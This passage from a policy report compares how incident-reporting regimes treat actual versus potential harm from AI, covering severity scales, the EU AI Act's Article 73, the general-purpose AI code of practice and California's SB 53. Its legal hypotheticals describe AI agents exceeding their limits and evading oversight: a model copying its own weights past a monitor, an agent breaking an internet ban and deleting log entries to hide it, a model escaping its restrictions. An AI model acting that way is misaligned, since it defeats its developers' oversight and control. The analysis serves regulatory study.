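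A hazard is serious if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The OECD's 2023 stocktaking had suggested a stricter test, a "high probability" of a serious incident. The triage tool's flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming each patient, so it might not have met the stricter test, though it is a serious hazard under the later definition.

The looser test makes the serious hazard category less useful in dangerous fields. Most faults in a car's steering or a hospital's diagnostic software could plausibly kill somebody, so most hazards in those fields will count as serious. The category also covers everything from a possible single death to a possible national catastrophe, because the OECD has three tiers for actual harm but only two for potential harm.

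### Scales that count what nearly happened

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, took the opposite approach in an earlier taxonomy, which Perset and colleagues quote as it stood in March 2023. It had five levels:

| Level | Harm to people | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied |
| Minor | None | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties |
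| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths | Material effects on financial, property, social or political interests, or on civil liberties |
| Severe | A small number of people killed or gravely injured | Significant disruption on at least a regional or national scale |
| Critical | Many people killed | Serious disruption on a national or global scale |

At every grade from "minor" up, a harm that nearly occurred counts the same as one that did. The red-light incident is therefore graded severe, because it almost killed a small number of people, and the grazed elbow is graded moderate, which is a sensible order for an investigator.

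This way of grading severity is a poor basis for counting harm, though. Ten events graded severe might all have killed someone, or might have injured no one. The triage tool's error would be graded severe whether the nurse caught it or the patient had a major heart attack at home. CSET's AI Harm Framework avoids this problem, at least for tangible harm, by labelling actual and potential harm separately.

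The nuclear industry's INES scale is a compromise between these approaches. Levels 1 to 3 are called anomaly, incident and serious incident. Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, from those with local consequences to major ones. INES covers effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation, and "defence in depth", meaning the layers of safeguards that prevent a fault from becoming an accident. An event that weakens those safeguards gets a rating even if it hurts nobody.

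A near-catastrophe can reach Level 3 but always ranks below an accident. It can still rank above an event that caused slight harm, which was not possible on the OECD's early scale.

Rating the safeguards also makes potential harm easier to assess, because engineers can check which ones failed. Suppose the robotaxi's camera, its backup sensor and its remote supervisor all missed the red light, and only luck saved the children. By analogy with INES, that incident should be rated higher than one in which an emergency brake was about to stop the car.

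### Words or numbers

A scale also needs boundaries between its levels. Perset and colleagues warn in their OECD paper that terms that can't be quantified risk being vague and subjective. They also note that a numerical threshold, though measurable, may be arbitrary, and that one set in US dollars may need adjusting from one country to another.

"Serious" is vague, and Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers have no measurable threshold for serious harm to someone's health. A literal reading of "irreversible", which seems more precise, would exclude most blackouts because engineers eventually restore almost every power grid.

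**China's cybersecurity rules.** China uses both words and numbers in its rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. They are not specific to AI, but they cover anyone who provides services through a network in China, which would include the company behind an online chatbot. The rules have four levels. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) gives the figures for the top three, and passing any one of them is enough:

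| Measure | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens whose personal information leaks | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan | Over 20 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |
| Outage of critical information infrastructure | Over 10 minutes in full, or 30 minutes for main functions | Over 1 hour in full, or 3 hours for main functions | Over 6 hours in full, or 24 hours for main functions |
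| Disruption of essential services such as water or electricity | Over 30% of the population of one or more municipalities, or over 100,000 people | Over 50% of the population of one or more municipalities, or over 1 million people | Over 50% of the population of one or more provinces, or over 10 million people |

The lowest level, "general", has no figures. It covers other incidents that pose "a certain threat" to the country or the public interest, or have a certain impact on them.

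An event must cause actual harm to be graded on this scale. By definition, a cybersecurity incident harms a network, a system or its data, and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Potential harm can then raise the level, because the rules also grade a leak of important data by the threat it poses to national security.

Thresholds defined in words can become unclear in translation, as the English versions of the rules show. In Latham & Watkins' version, both a "major" and a "relatively major" leak pose a "serious threat". *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, uses "relatively serious threat" for the lower level. A reader of the first version could not use the threat to tell the two levels apart, but the difference between 1 million and 10 million people stays clear in translation.

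Despite the clear numerical thresholds, law firms disagree about which incidents must be reported. Zhong Lun advises that the duty starts at the "relatively major" level, and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) describes it the same way. Latham & Watkins reads the rules as covering general incidents too. The disagreement matters because companies have at most four hours to report.

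China deals with potential harm separately, under other regulations in force since January 2025. Companies that discover risks such as security flaws in network products or services must report them within 24 hours if they threaten national security or the public interest, even when no harm has occurred.

**The US crash-reporting order.** The US road-safety agency NHTSA mostly uses easily checked facts in place of both adjectives and sums of money. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since 16 June 2025 to companies that make or operate automated vehicles, and to makers of driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. The company has five days to report if:

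- someone dies
- someone goes to hospital for medical treatment
- a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deploys
- a vehicle needs towing away (only if an automated vehicle was involved).

The facts on the list serve as a proxy for how serious an injury was, so nobody has to judge that directly. The proxy is imperfect, because a person may go to hospital with a trivial injury or stay at home with a severe one.

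The company must report other crashes of automated vehicles by the middle of the following month if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. The order also covers less damaging crashes if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. For example, the company must report a crash in which its robotaxi does $200 of damage to a bollard, but not one in which another car taps the robotaxi from behind and does equal damage. The two extra conditions reduce the order's reliance on an arbitrary $1,000 threshold, which helps because a collision that does little damage can reveal a dangerous defect.

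An earlier version of the order required reports of all crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which seeks a three-year extension of the current requirements, estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. The drop is due partly to the narrower rules and partly to companies' growing experience.

The order does not cover near misses, because a "crash" must involve a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The agency can still use information about other events when it investigates defects, but the order does not require anyone to supply it.

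Using percentages addresses part of the OECD's objection to numbers. China's threshold of 1 million citizens would be useless in Iceland, which has fewer inhabitants, but a threshold of 30% of a town's population makes sense anywhere. DORA, the EU's rules for digital incidents in finance, also combines percentages with absolute numbers. Gomez and colleagues cite its thresholds as a workable compromise: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, at least two member states affected, or a financial impact above €100,000.

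Grading severity by numbers still favours harms that people can count. California's law sets thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars, so it would miss a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, an example given by Gomez and colleagues. Head counts also don't reflect who the victims are. A chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to most users, but existing severity scales do not adjust for that difference.

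### The red light and the grazed elbow on each scale

The table shows grades for the two robotaxi events, assuming that the fault behind the red-light event affects cars in other cities and that the knock to the cyclist could not credibly have caused much more than a grazed elbow. The INES entries are analogies.

| Scale | Red light, nobody hurt | Grazed elbow | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
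| OECD experts' early ladder | Near miss | Incident | The graze |
| OECD definitions of 2024 | Serious hazard | Incident | The graze, if read as one ladder |
| CSET's five levels | Severe | Moderate | The red light |
| INES | Up to Level 3, depending on the safeguards left | A low level | The red light, if few safeguards were left |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Not covered | Not covered | Neither |
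| NHTSA's order | No report | Report within five days | The graze |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | "Alert" (share information) | "Discard" (no international response) | The red light |
| Two grades per event | Actual: none. Potential: serious | Actual: minor. Potential: minor | The graze for actual harm, the red light for potential harm |

NHTSA's result is the most striking because its order is the only instrument in the table that legally requires reports of events like these. The result is easier to defend as a rule about evidence than as a judgement of severity, because a company can easily establish that its car struck a cyclist, while a near miss is harder to define.

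### Many small harms

All these scales work best on one event at a time. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly charges 3,000 customers €40 each. No single charge would interest a regulator, but together they come to:

3,000 × €40 = €120,000

That is above DORA's threshold of €100,000. DORA requires financial firms to add up incidents that share a root cause, so the bank cannot treat the charges as 3,000 trivial events. The OECD's definitions also allow events to be combined, for both incidents and hazards, but Perset and Aranda do not specify which events belong together or over what period.

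Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that happen within a set period and share a technical, capability-related or contextual cause. They tried this on the sexualised images of real people, including children, that users of the Grok chatbot made without consent. At the peak, users made about 6,700 an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 out of 5, while they rated the millions of images together at 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, no category of harm scored above 3, because the images did moderate harm in several categories and the scale had no way to combine them. Grouping incidents is therefore not enough when the harm is also spread across categories.

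Some harm is continuous and cannot be divided into separate events. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure does not measure how many of them the chatbot harmed, but any harm it does to them is continuous. A duty to report whenever such harm is present would never end, but without one the regulator might never learn of the harm.

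Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance, where firms track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and report abnormal increases. A baseline can make a bad situation look normal, however, because a chatbot that has harmed users at the same high rate since its launch would never show an increase. The Bank of England's rules on operational resilience require firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. A similar ceiling for AI would catch harm that is steady but too high, though someone would have to decide where to set it.

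## The EU AI Act: from "might have led" to "leads"

The EU AI Act requires an incident with a high-risk AI system to be reported only if harm has occurred, and the harm must usually be serious. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, also required the harm to be serious but did not require it to have occurred. It defined a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to certain harms. Article 3(49) of the Act, adopted in 2024, keeps only "directly or indirectly leads to".

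### Who removed potential harm

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, each adopted their own version of the proposal and then negotiated a joint text. The Council's negotiating paper, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), shows the versions side by side.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Draft agreement, November 2023 |
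|---|---|---|---|---|
| What occurs | An incident | An incident or malfunction | An incident or malfunction | An incident or malfunction |
| Link to harm | "leads, might have led or might lead" | "leads" | "leads, might have led or might lead" | "leads" |
| Fundamental rights | Not in the definition | Breach of obligations meant to protect them | Breach of the rights themselves | Breach of obligations meant to protect them |

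All four versions also cover death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The governments therefore removed potential harm from the definition at some point before the Council adopted its version on 6 December 2022. Parliament voted to keep it in June 2023, but the draft agreement of 24 November used the Council's wording.

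The paper's entry for the definition gives no reason for the change. The definition is not among the twelve topics that the paper lists for political negotiation, such as fines and bans on certain uses of AI. The paper marks it as ready for approval, which suggests that Parliament's negotiators gave up the reference to potential harm in technical talks.

The governments may have worried about the number of reports. In its draft guidance of September 2025, the European Commission describes the limit to serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that need no action from authorities. But that passage is about infringements of rights, and the Commission wrote it almost three years after the Council's vote, so it is weak evidence of what the governments were thinking.

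Suppose an AI system in a lift keeps the doors open while someone is standing between them. It fails to detect a small child, and her father pulls her clear as the doors close. The provider would have had to report this under the 2021 wording, because the failure might have led to a serious injury, but it is not a serious incident under the final wording.

Parliament's version would have gone furthest because it covered potential harm and included the word "malfunctioning". A malfunction can last for months without any particular event. If engineers found that the lift's system had stopped detecting small children, that alone could have counted as a serious incident.

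The change matters less in fields where other EU laws cover potential harm. Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, reports only infringements of rights. Other harms fall under medical-device law, which still includes events that "might have led" to them. A separate directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services. Cars and aircraft have their own rules, so the robotaxis in the earlier examples are outside the AI Act's reporting duty altogether.

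The AI Act's reporting duty does not cover near misses in the remaining uses, such as recruitment, education and policing, or in the remaining products, such as lifts and toys.

### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) lists four kinds of harm, any one of which is enough:

- (a) death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
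- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised them for it. In its draft guidance, the Commission tries to make them more precise.

The draft sets a fairly low threshold for serious harm to health. A hospital stay, a temporary impairment of a bodily function, or a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant daily activities is enough. Medical treatment also counts if its purpose is to prevent a life-threatening injury or an impairment, so treatment can be actual harm even when it averts the injury. If a high-risk AI toy encourages a child to swallow a battery and surgeons remove the battery before it burns her, the operation itself counts as serious harm. If her mother takes the battery away before she swallows it, there is no harm and nothing to report.

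The draft treats a disruption of critical infrastructure as irreversible if, for example, someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or if patient records are lost and nobody can reconstruct them. The disruption must have happened, but it can count as serious if it might result in an imminent threat to life. The NIS2 directive, by contrast, also requires reports of incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption.

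Two passages in the draft do not fit together well. The first explains when an outage reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act. According to the later passage, the Act requires providers of AI systems for electricity, water and similar services to report only infringements of rights, because NIS2 and another directive cover the rest. One of its examples is a system that decides where to cut power during a shortage and systematically chooses low-income areas. If the later passage is right, (b) has little effect.

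**Property and the environment.** Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a lift that cost €40,000, the minimum is:

€40,000 × 5% = €2,000

The same rule gives a minimum of €1.50 for a €30 toy, so a broken toy could pass both tests. The draft avoids this absurd result only because the scale and monetary value of the harm also count. For environmental harm, it refers to other EU laws, whose criteria include the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

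**Fundamental rights.** The word "serious" is missing from (c), so on a literal reading it could cover any breach, even the missed privacy assessment in the earlier example. The draft rejects this reading. It would limit reports to infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples are:

- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender
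- a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods
- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from some ethnic backgrounds.

None of these examples requires proof that a particular person lost a job or a loan, so here the infringement itself is the actual harm.

The limit to large-scale infringements is sensible policy, but it is not in the Act, and the Commission cannot add a condition to a law through guidance. A court could decide that discrimination against a single applicant is enough. An example in the draft gives some support to that reading. A credit-scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable, and a lender refuses the loan. The example seems to belong under (c), even though one refusal is not large-scale, because a refused loan is hardly serious harm to health or property.

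### Doubt about the cause, but not about the harm

Under the Act, a serious incident requires an "incident or malfunctioning" as well as harm, but the Act defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning". *AI Act incident notification* notes that EU digital laws often use "event" for something that could lead to an incident, while the OECD uses "event" in its definition of an incident. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. It does not strictly separate the two, and its examples of both include sudden drops in accuracy and temporary downtime.

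The incident or malfunction must have caused the harm. Under the draft's test, this means that "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred" without it. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

This is narrower than the OECD's definition, which could cover the earlier case of the AI route planner and the injured cyclist. The draft's test compares what happened with what would have happened without the malfunction, and the planner did not malfunction.

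The draft also excludes harm from uses that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen, and from users' unexpected errors. If a school used a recruitment system to mark exams and it marked them unfairly, the provider would probably not have to report this.

A provider does not have to be certain of the cause before it reports. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

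"Reasonable likelihood" may sound like a reference to potential harm, but it applies only to the cause of harm that has already happened:

| What the provider believes about the AI system's part | Harm occurred | Harm nearly occurred |
|---|---|---|
| It was the cause | Report | No report |
| It was reasonably likely to be the cause | Report | No report |
| It may have been the cause | Report if someone died | No report |

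As a result, regulators can receive reports of cases where the evidence of an AI failure is weak and miss cases where it is stronger. Suppose a lift's doors close on a woman and break her hip. The provider thinks its AI system probably failed to detect her, although a worn motor could also explain the accident, so it has to report. In the case of the child whose father pulled her clear, a recording proves that the system failed, but the provider doesn't have to report a serious incident because she wasn't hurt.

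The draft is unclear about how much doubt is acceptable. It explains causation in terms of harm that was "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to have occurred without the malfunction, as if these meant the same thing. If engineers think there is a 30% chance that the AI system caused the broken hip and a 70% chance that the motor did, the system is not the more probable cause, but many people would still call 30% a reasonable likelihood. If the woman had died, suspicion would have been enough to require the provider to report.

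These rules are harder to apply when it is unclear whether anyone was harmed. Suppose a provider learns that its recruitment system has been misreading certain foreign qualifications, but does not know whether any employer rejected applicants because of it. The reporting deadline runs from the day someone becomes aware of a serious incident, and the investigation that Article 73 requires comes after the report. A provider could therefore delay its report by not looking for victims, although a separate duty to monitor products after sale limits this.

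### Deadlines

Providers have to report immediately once they have established the link or its likelihood. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement"
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

A provider that does not yet have all the facts can submit an incomplete report and finish it later. The draft guidance recommends this when it is still unclear after two days whether a disruption is irreversible. The guidance therefore allows for uncertainty about the severity of the harm as well as its cause.

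The report goes to the authority that supervises products in the country where the incident occurred, which has seven days to take appropriate measures. Meanwhile the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, but it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system, often learns of harm before the provider does. Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident should inform the provider within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

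### Where likely harm still counts

The Council's negotiators removed potential harm from the definition of a serious incident but accepted Parliament's term "widespread infringement", which includes it. A widespread infringement is an act or omission that breaks EU laws protecting individuals and "has harmed or is likely to harm" their collective interests in several countries. In one version, the harm must affect people in at least two member states other than the one where the act took place or the company is based. In the other, the same operator must be committing infringements with common features in at least three member states at once. The draft guidance lists public health, environmental protection and the working of democratic institutions as examples of collective interests.

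Article 73 sets a two-day deadline for reporting "a widespread infringement or a serious incident" involving critical infrastructure. The word "or" suggests that a widespread infringement is reportable in its own right, even if harm is only likely. Under the Commission's draft guidance, however, a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident. The structure of the article supports the Commission's reading, because the two-day rule only changes the deadline for reports that the first paragraph requires, and that paragraph covers only serious incidents.

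The Commission reads the Act to mean that likely harm can shorten the deadline for reporting an incident but cannot create a duty to report one. Suppose a recruitment system rejects applicants from one ethnic group in three countries. The discrimination is a serious incident, which must be reported within 15 days. If it also breaks EU law in the same way in all three countries and is likely to harm people's collective interests there, the deadline falls to two days.

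The Act covers potential harm more directly through duties that arise when a system "presents a risk". This idea, used in Article 79, comes from product-safety law. A system presents a risk if it could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, even if nobody has been harmed.

Three articles use the idea:

- Under Article 20, a provider that becomes aware of such a risk in its high-risk system must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.
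- Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system may present such a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system.
- Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents such a risk must evaluate it, and can order the company to correct or withdraw it.

These duties depend on the state of the system, so an event such as a near miss matters only as evidence of that state. If the lift failed to detect the child because of a dirty camera lens, and the provider cleans the lens, the system may present no unacceptable risk. If the provider finds that the system misses most small children, it has to inform the authorities, even without a near miss.

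The duty in Article 20 starts when the provider becomes aware of the risk, whereas a bare risk estimate provides no starting point. Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 sets a deadline in days. The provider also still has to judge for itself whether the risk is acceptable. A rule on near misses would leave less to the provider's judgement, because an event with a date and witnesses is harder to explain away.

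### General-purpose models

The Act sets a separate reporting duty for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days. The definition of a serious incident does not quite fit these models, because it refers to AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system.

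*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) addresses both problems. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Commitment 9, on serious incidents, sets the same reporting deadlines as Article 73: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for the other harms in Article 3(49). It also explicitly includes mental harm.

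Under the code, the period has a slightly different starting point, which is when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a newspaper reports a suicide and the family discovers months later that the person had been using a chatbot, the company's 10 days would begin only when it learned that the chatbot was involved.

As in Article 73, a company must report even if it is unsure of the cause, as long as it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

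The code also requires companies to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days, an outcome that is not in Article 3(49). Such breaches include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether a thief gains access to them or the model itself moves them out of secure storage.

When someone steals a model's weights, the main danger to the public is the potential harm from what the thief might do with them, such as removing the safeguards and using the model for attacks. The code treats the breach itself as the outcome, so it is reportable without anyone having to show what happened next. Article 3(49) treats infringements of rights the same way.

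A company might object that the breach is not a serious incident, because the code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions where they conflict with the code, and none of the four harms in Article 3(49) is a security breach. However, the Commission's draft guidance notes that Article 3(49) defines the term only for AI systems, so the definition for models could be different. The glossary also does not explain when a breach is "serious". These questions affect how to classify OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, which a later section examines.

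The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". If a model under test tries to copy its weights to an outside server and a monitoring program blocks the transfer, this is a near miss, and the five-day deadline does not apply. If the transfer succeeds, the company has to report it even if engineers delete the copy an hour later.

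Companies that sign the code still have to consider near misses when identifying the risks of their models. If a near miss suggests that those risks are unacceptable, the company has to reassess its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages risks. Near misses involving similar models at other companies can also count.

The AI Office learns about near misses mainly as background to actual harm. A company reporting a serious incident must include any related patterns it has detected, such as data on near misses, but it can leave these out of the first report and supply them later. The Office might also learn of a near miss indirectly, because a company that changes its safety framework must explain why and give the Office access to the new version within five business days.

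The code also gives a good reason to record events before anyone is hurt. Information about what led to an incident is often scattered, and the company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the harm. Samwald and colleagues therefore want companies to track relevant information beforehand. These records make the code more useful for learning than its reporting deadlines suggest, but the lessons stay mostly inside the company.

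### What applies in December 2026

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed many of them shortly before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

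The delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the Omnibus did not delay still began to apply on that date.

But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A regulator could argue that the Act's list of high-risk uses is already clear enough to apply. The provider of a recruitment system could answer that its system is not legally high-risk until December 2027.

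The provider has the better argument, because of a rule on older systems that the Omnibus also amended. The Act applies to systems on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly from then on. There are exceptions for prohibited uses and some large government databases, and systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. On a literal reading, the provider of a recruitment system already on sale has no reporting duty under Article 73 today.

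For some systems, the exemption could last much longer than the delay. The new dates depend on when a company sold the first unit of a type and model, so it can keep selling units under the old rules. A company that first sells a recruitment system to private employers in November 2027, and never significantly changes the design, could still be selling the system in 2035 without having to report serious incidents. Most AI products change often, so this may be rare, but a company could put off an improvement to keep the exemption.

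The delay also affects the reporting of potential harm. Articles 20 and 26, which require companies to tell authorities about risks before anyone is hurt, were both postponed. The Omnibus did not postpone the authorities' powers under Article 79, but for now the authorities have to find out about dangerous systems in other ways.

The duty for general-purpose models is not affected and has applied since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. It is therefore the main AI-specific duty to report serious incidents that currently has practical effect in the EU.

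| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents with general-purpose models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Report serious incidents with high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 formally, but probably December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
| Inform authorities of risks from listed uses such as recruitment (Articles 20 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Inform authorities of risks from AI in products such as lifts and toys (Articles 20 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |

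The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will generally report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same goes for high-risk systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Industrial machinery has moved out of Article 73 into its own law. The Commission has to add equivalent reporting requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

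The guidance on Article 73 is still unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft appeared on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The public could comment until 7 November, and Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. In several places, the draft has only a bracketed ellipsis where an example should be. A company that decides not to report a small infringement of rights is therefore relying on a limit that appears in the draft but not in the Act.

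## The US state laws on frontier AI

Three US states require developers to report serious failures of frontier models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share the same definition of a "critical safety incident", according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The definition covers four kinds of event. Three count only if they have done actual harm, but a model's deception of its developer can count before anyone is hurt.

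California's governor signed the first of these laws in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

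The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists these events:

| Event | What makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights without permission | It results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| The developer or user loses control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury |
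| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | It shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed |

Under SB 53, a theft of model weights becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in death or injury. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights in January and uses them in October to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because the staff cannot open her records. The developer has nothing to report in January, and it may never learn about the death because it cannot see what the thief does with the copy. Under the EU's code of practice, a serious breach of this kind is reportable within five days, whether or not it leads to harm.

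SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but it requires that the loss physically injure someone. If a model escaped its restrictions and wiped the records of a hundred companies, causing $400 million of damage, the event would not qualify under this heading. The damage would also be too small to count as a catastrophe, so the developer would have to report the event only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. But the law sets no minimum for bodily injury, so a loss of control that broke one person's finger would be reportable.

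### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

A catastrophic risk, in SB 53, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. Either more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property must exceed $1 billion. The disaster must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

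- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

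The two thresholds are separate, so an attack that seriously injures 50 people and does $900 million of damage meets neither. Because the harm must come from a single incident, deaths from many unrelated conversations with a chatbot do not count together toward the threshold.

The condition about human oversight excludes some very large harms. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid that causes $2 billion in damage, the model arguably had meaningful human supervision. The developer could then argue that the definition does not cover the attack.

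It is also unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has materialised. Suppose someone uses a model's expert instructions to carry out a nerve agent attack in a railway station, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 20. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer, so the event is reportable only as harm from a catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that no such risk has materialised, because there were only 32 casualties. A regulator could answer that the risk of a mass-casualty attack did materialise, but the attack did less harm than it might have.

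Arnold and Llerena treat the numbers as a minimum for actual harm and call this an "exceptionally high bar" for a basic reporting duty. On their reading, SB 53 would not require a report of the attack on the station. The regulator's reading fits the law's purpose better, but the developer's is closer to the ordinary meaning of a risk "materialising", which is that what people feared has happened.

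### Deception that has harmed nobody

A model's deception is reportable only if all of these conditions hold together:

- The model uses deceptive techniques.
- It uses them against its own developer.
- They serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

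The deception clause is the only part of SB 53's incident definition that covers potential harm, since none of its conditions requires harm to have occurred. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* describes SB 53 as requiring reports only in cases of physical harm, which overlooks both deception and a billion dollars of damage to property.

A company might use an AI agent it developed to write software internally, and bar the agent from the internet. If the agent connected anyway and deleted the activity log entries that would reveal the connection, it would appear to be deceiving its developer to defeat the company's monitoring, when nobody was testing for deception.

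It is hard to say whether the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent used the connection only to download a newer programming tool, the company might argue that the agent did nothing to make a catastrophe more likely. A critic might reply that a model able to hide its tracks when doing something trivial could also hide them when helping to build a weapon. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, or how large an increase is material.

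If the agent had broken the same restriction without deception, leaving its log intact, its conduct would not have qualified. The model that filed 20 visa applications on a real government website also seems to fall outside the definition, because nothing in Anthropic's account, as Hoefer reports it, suggests that the model tried to conceal this. Deceiving anyone other than the developer does not count either. If a model misled a hospital that was using it, the developer would have to report this only if it led to one of the listed harms.

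The law excludes only evaluations meant to bring out this kind of deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, overstates the exception when it describes the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". If a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the deception can still be reportable, which matters for the Hugging Face breach.

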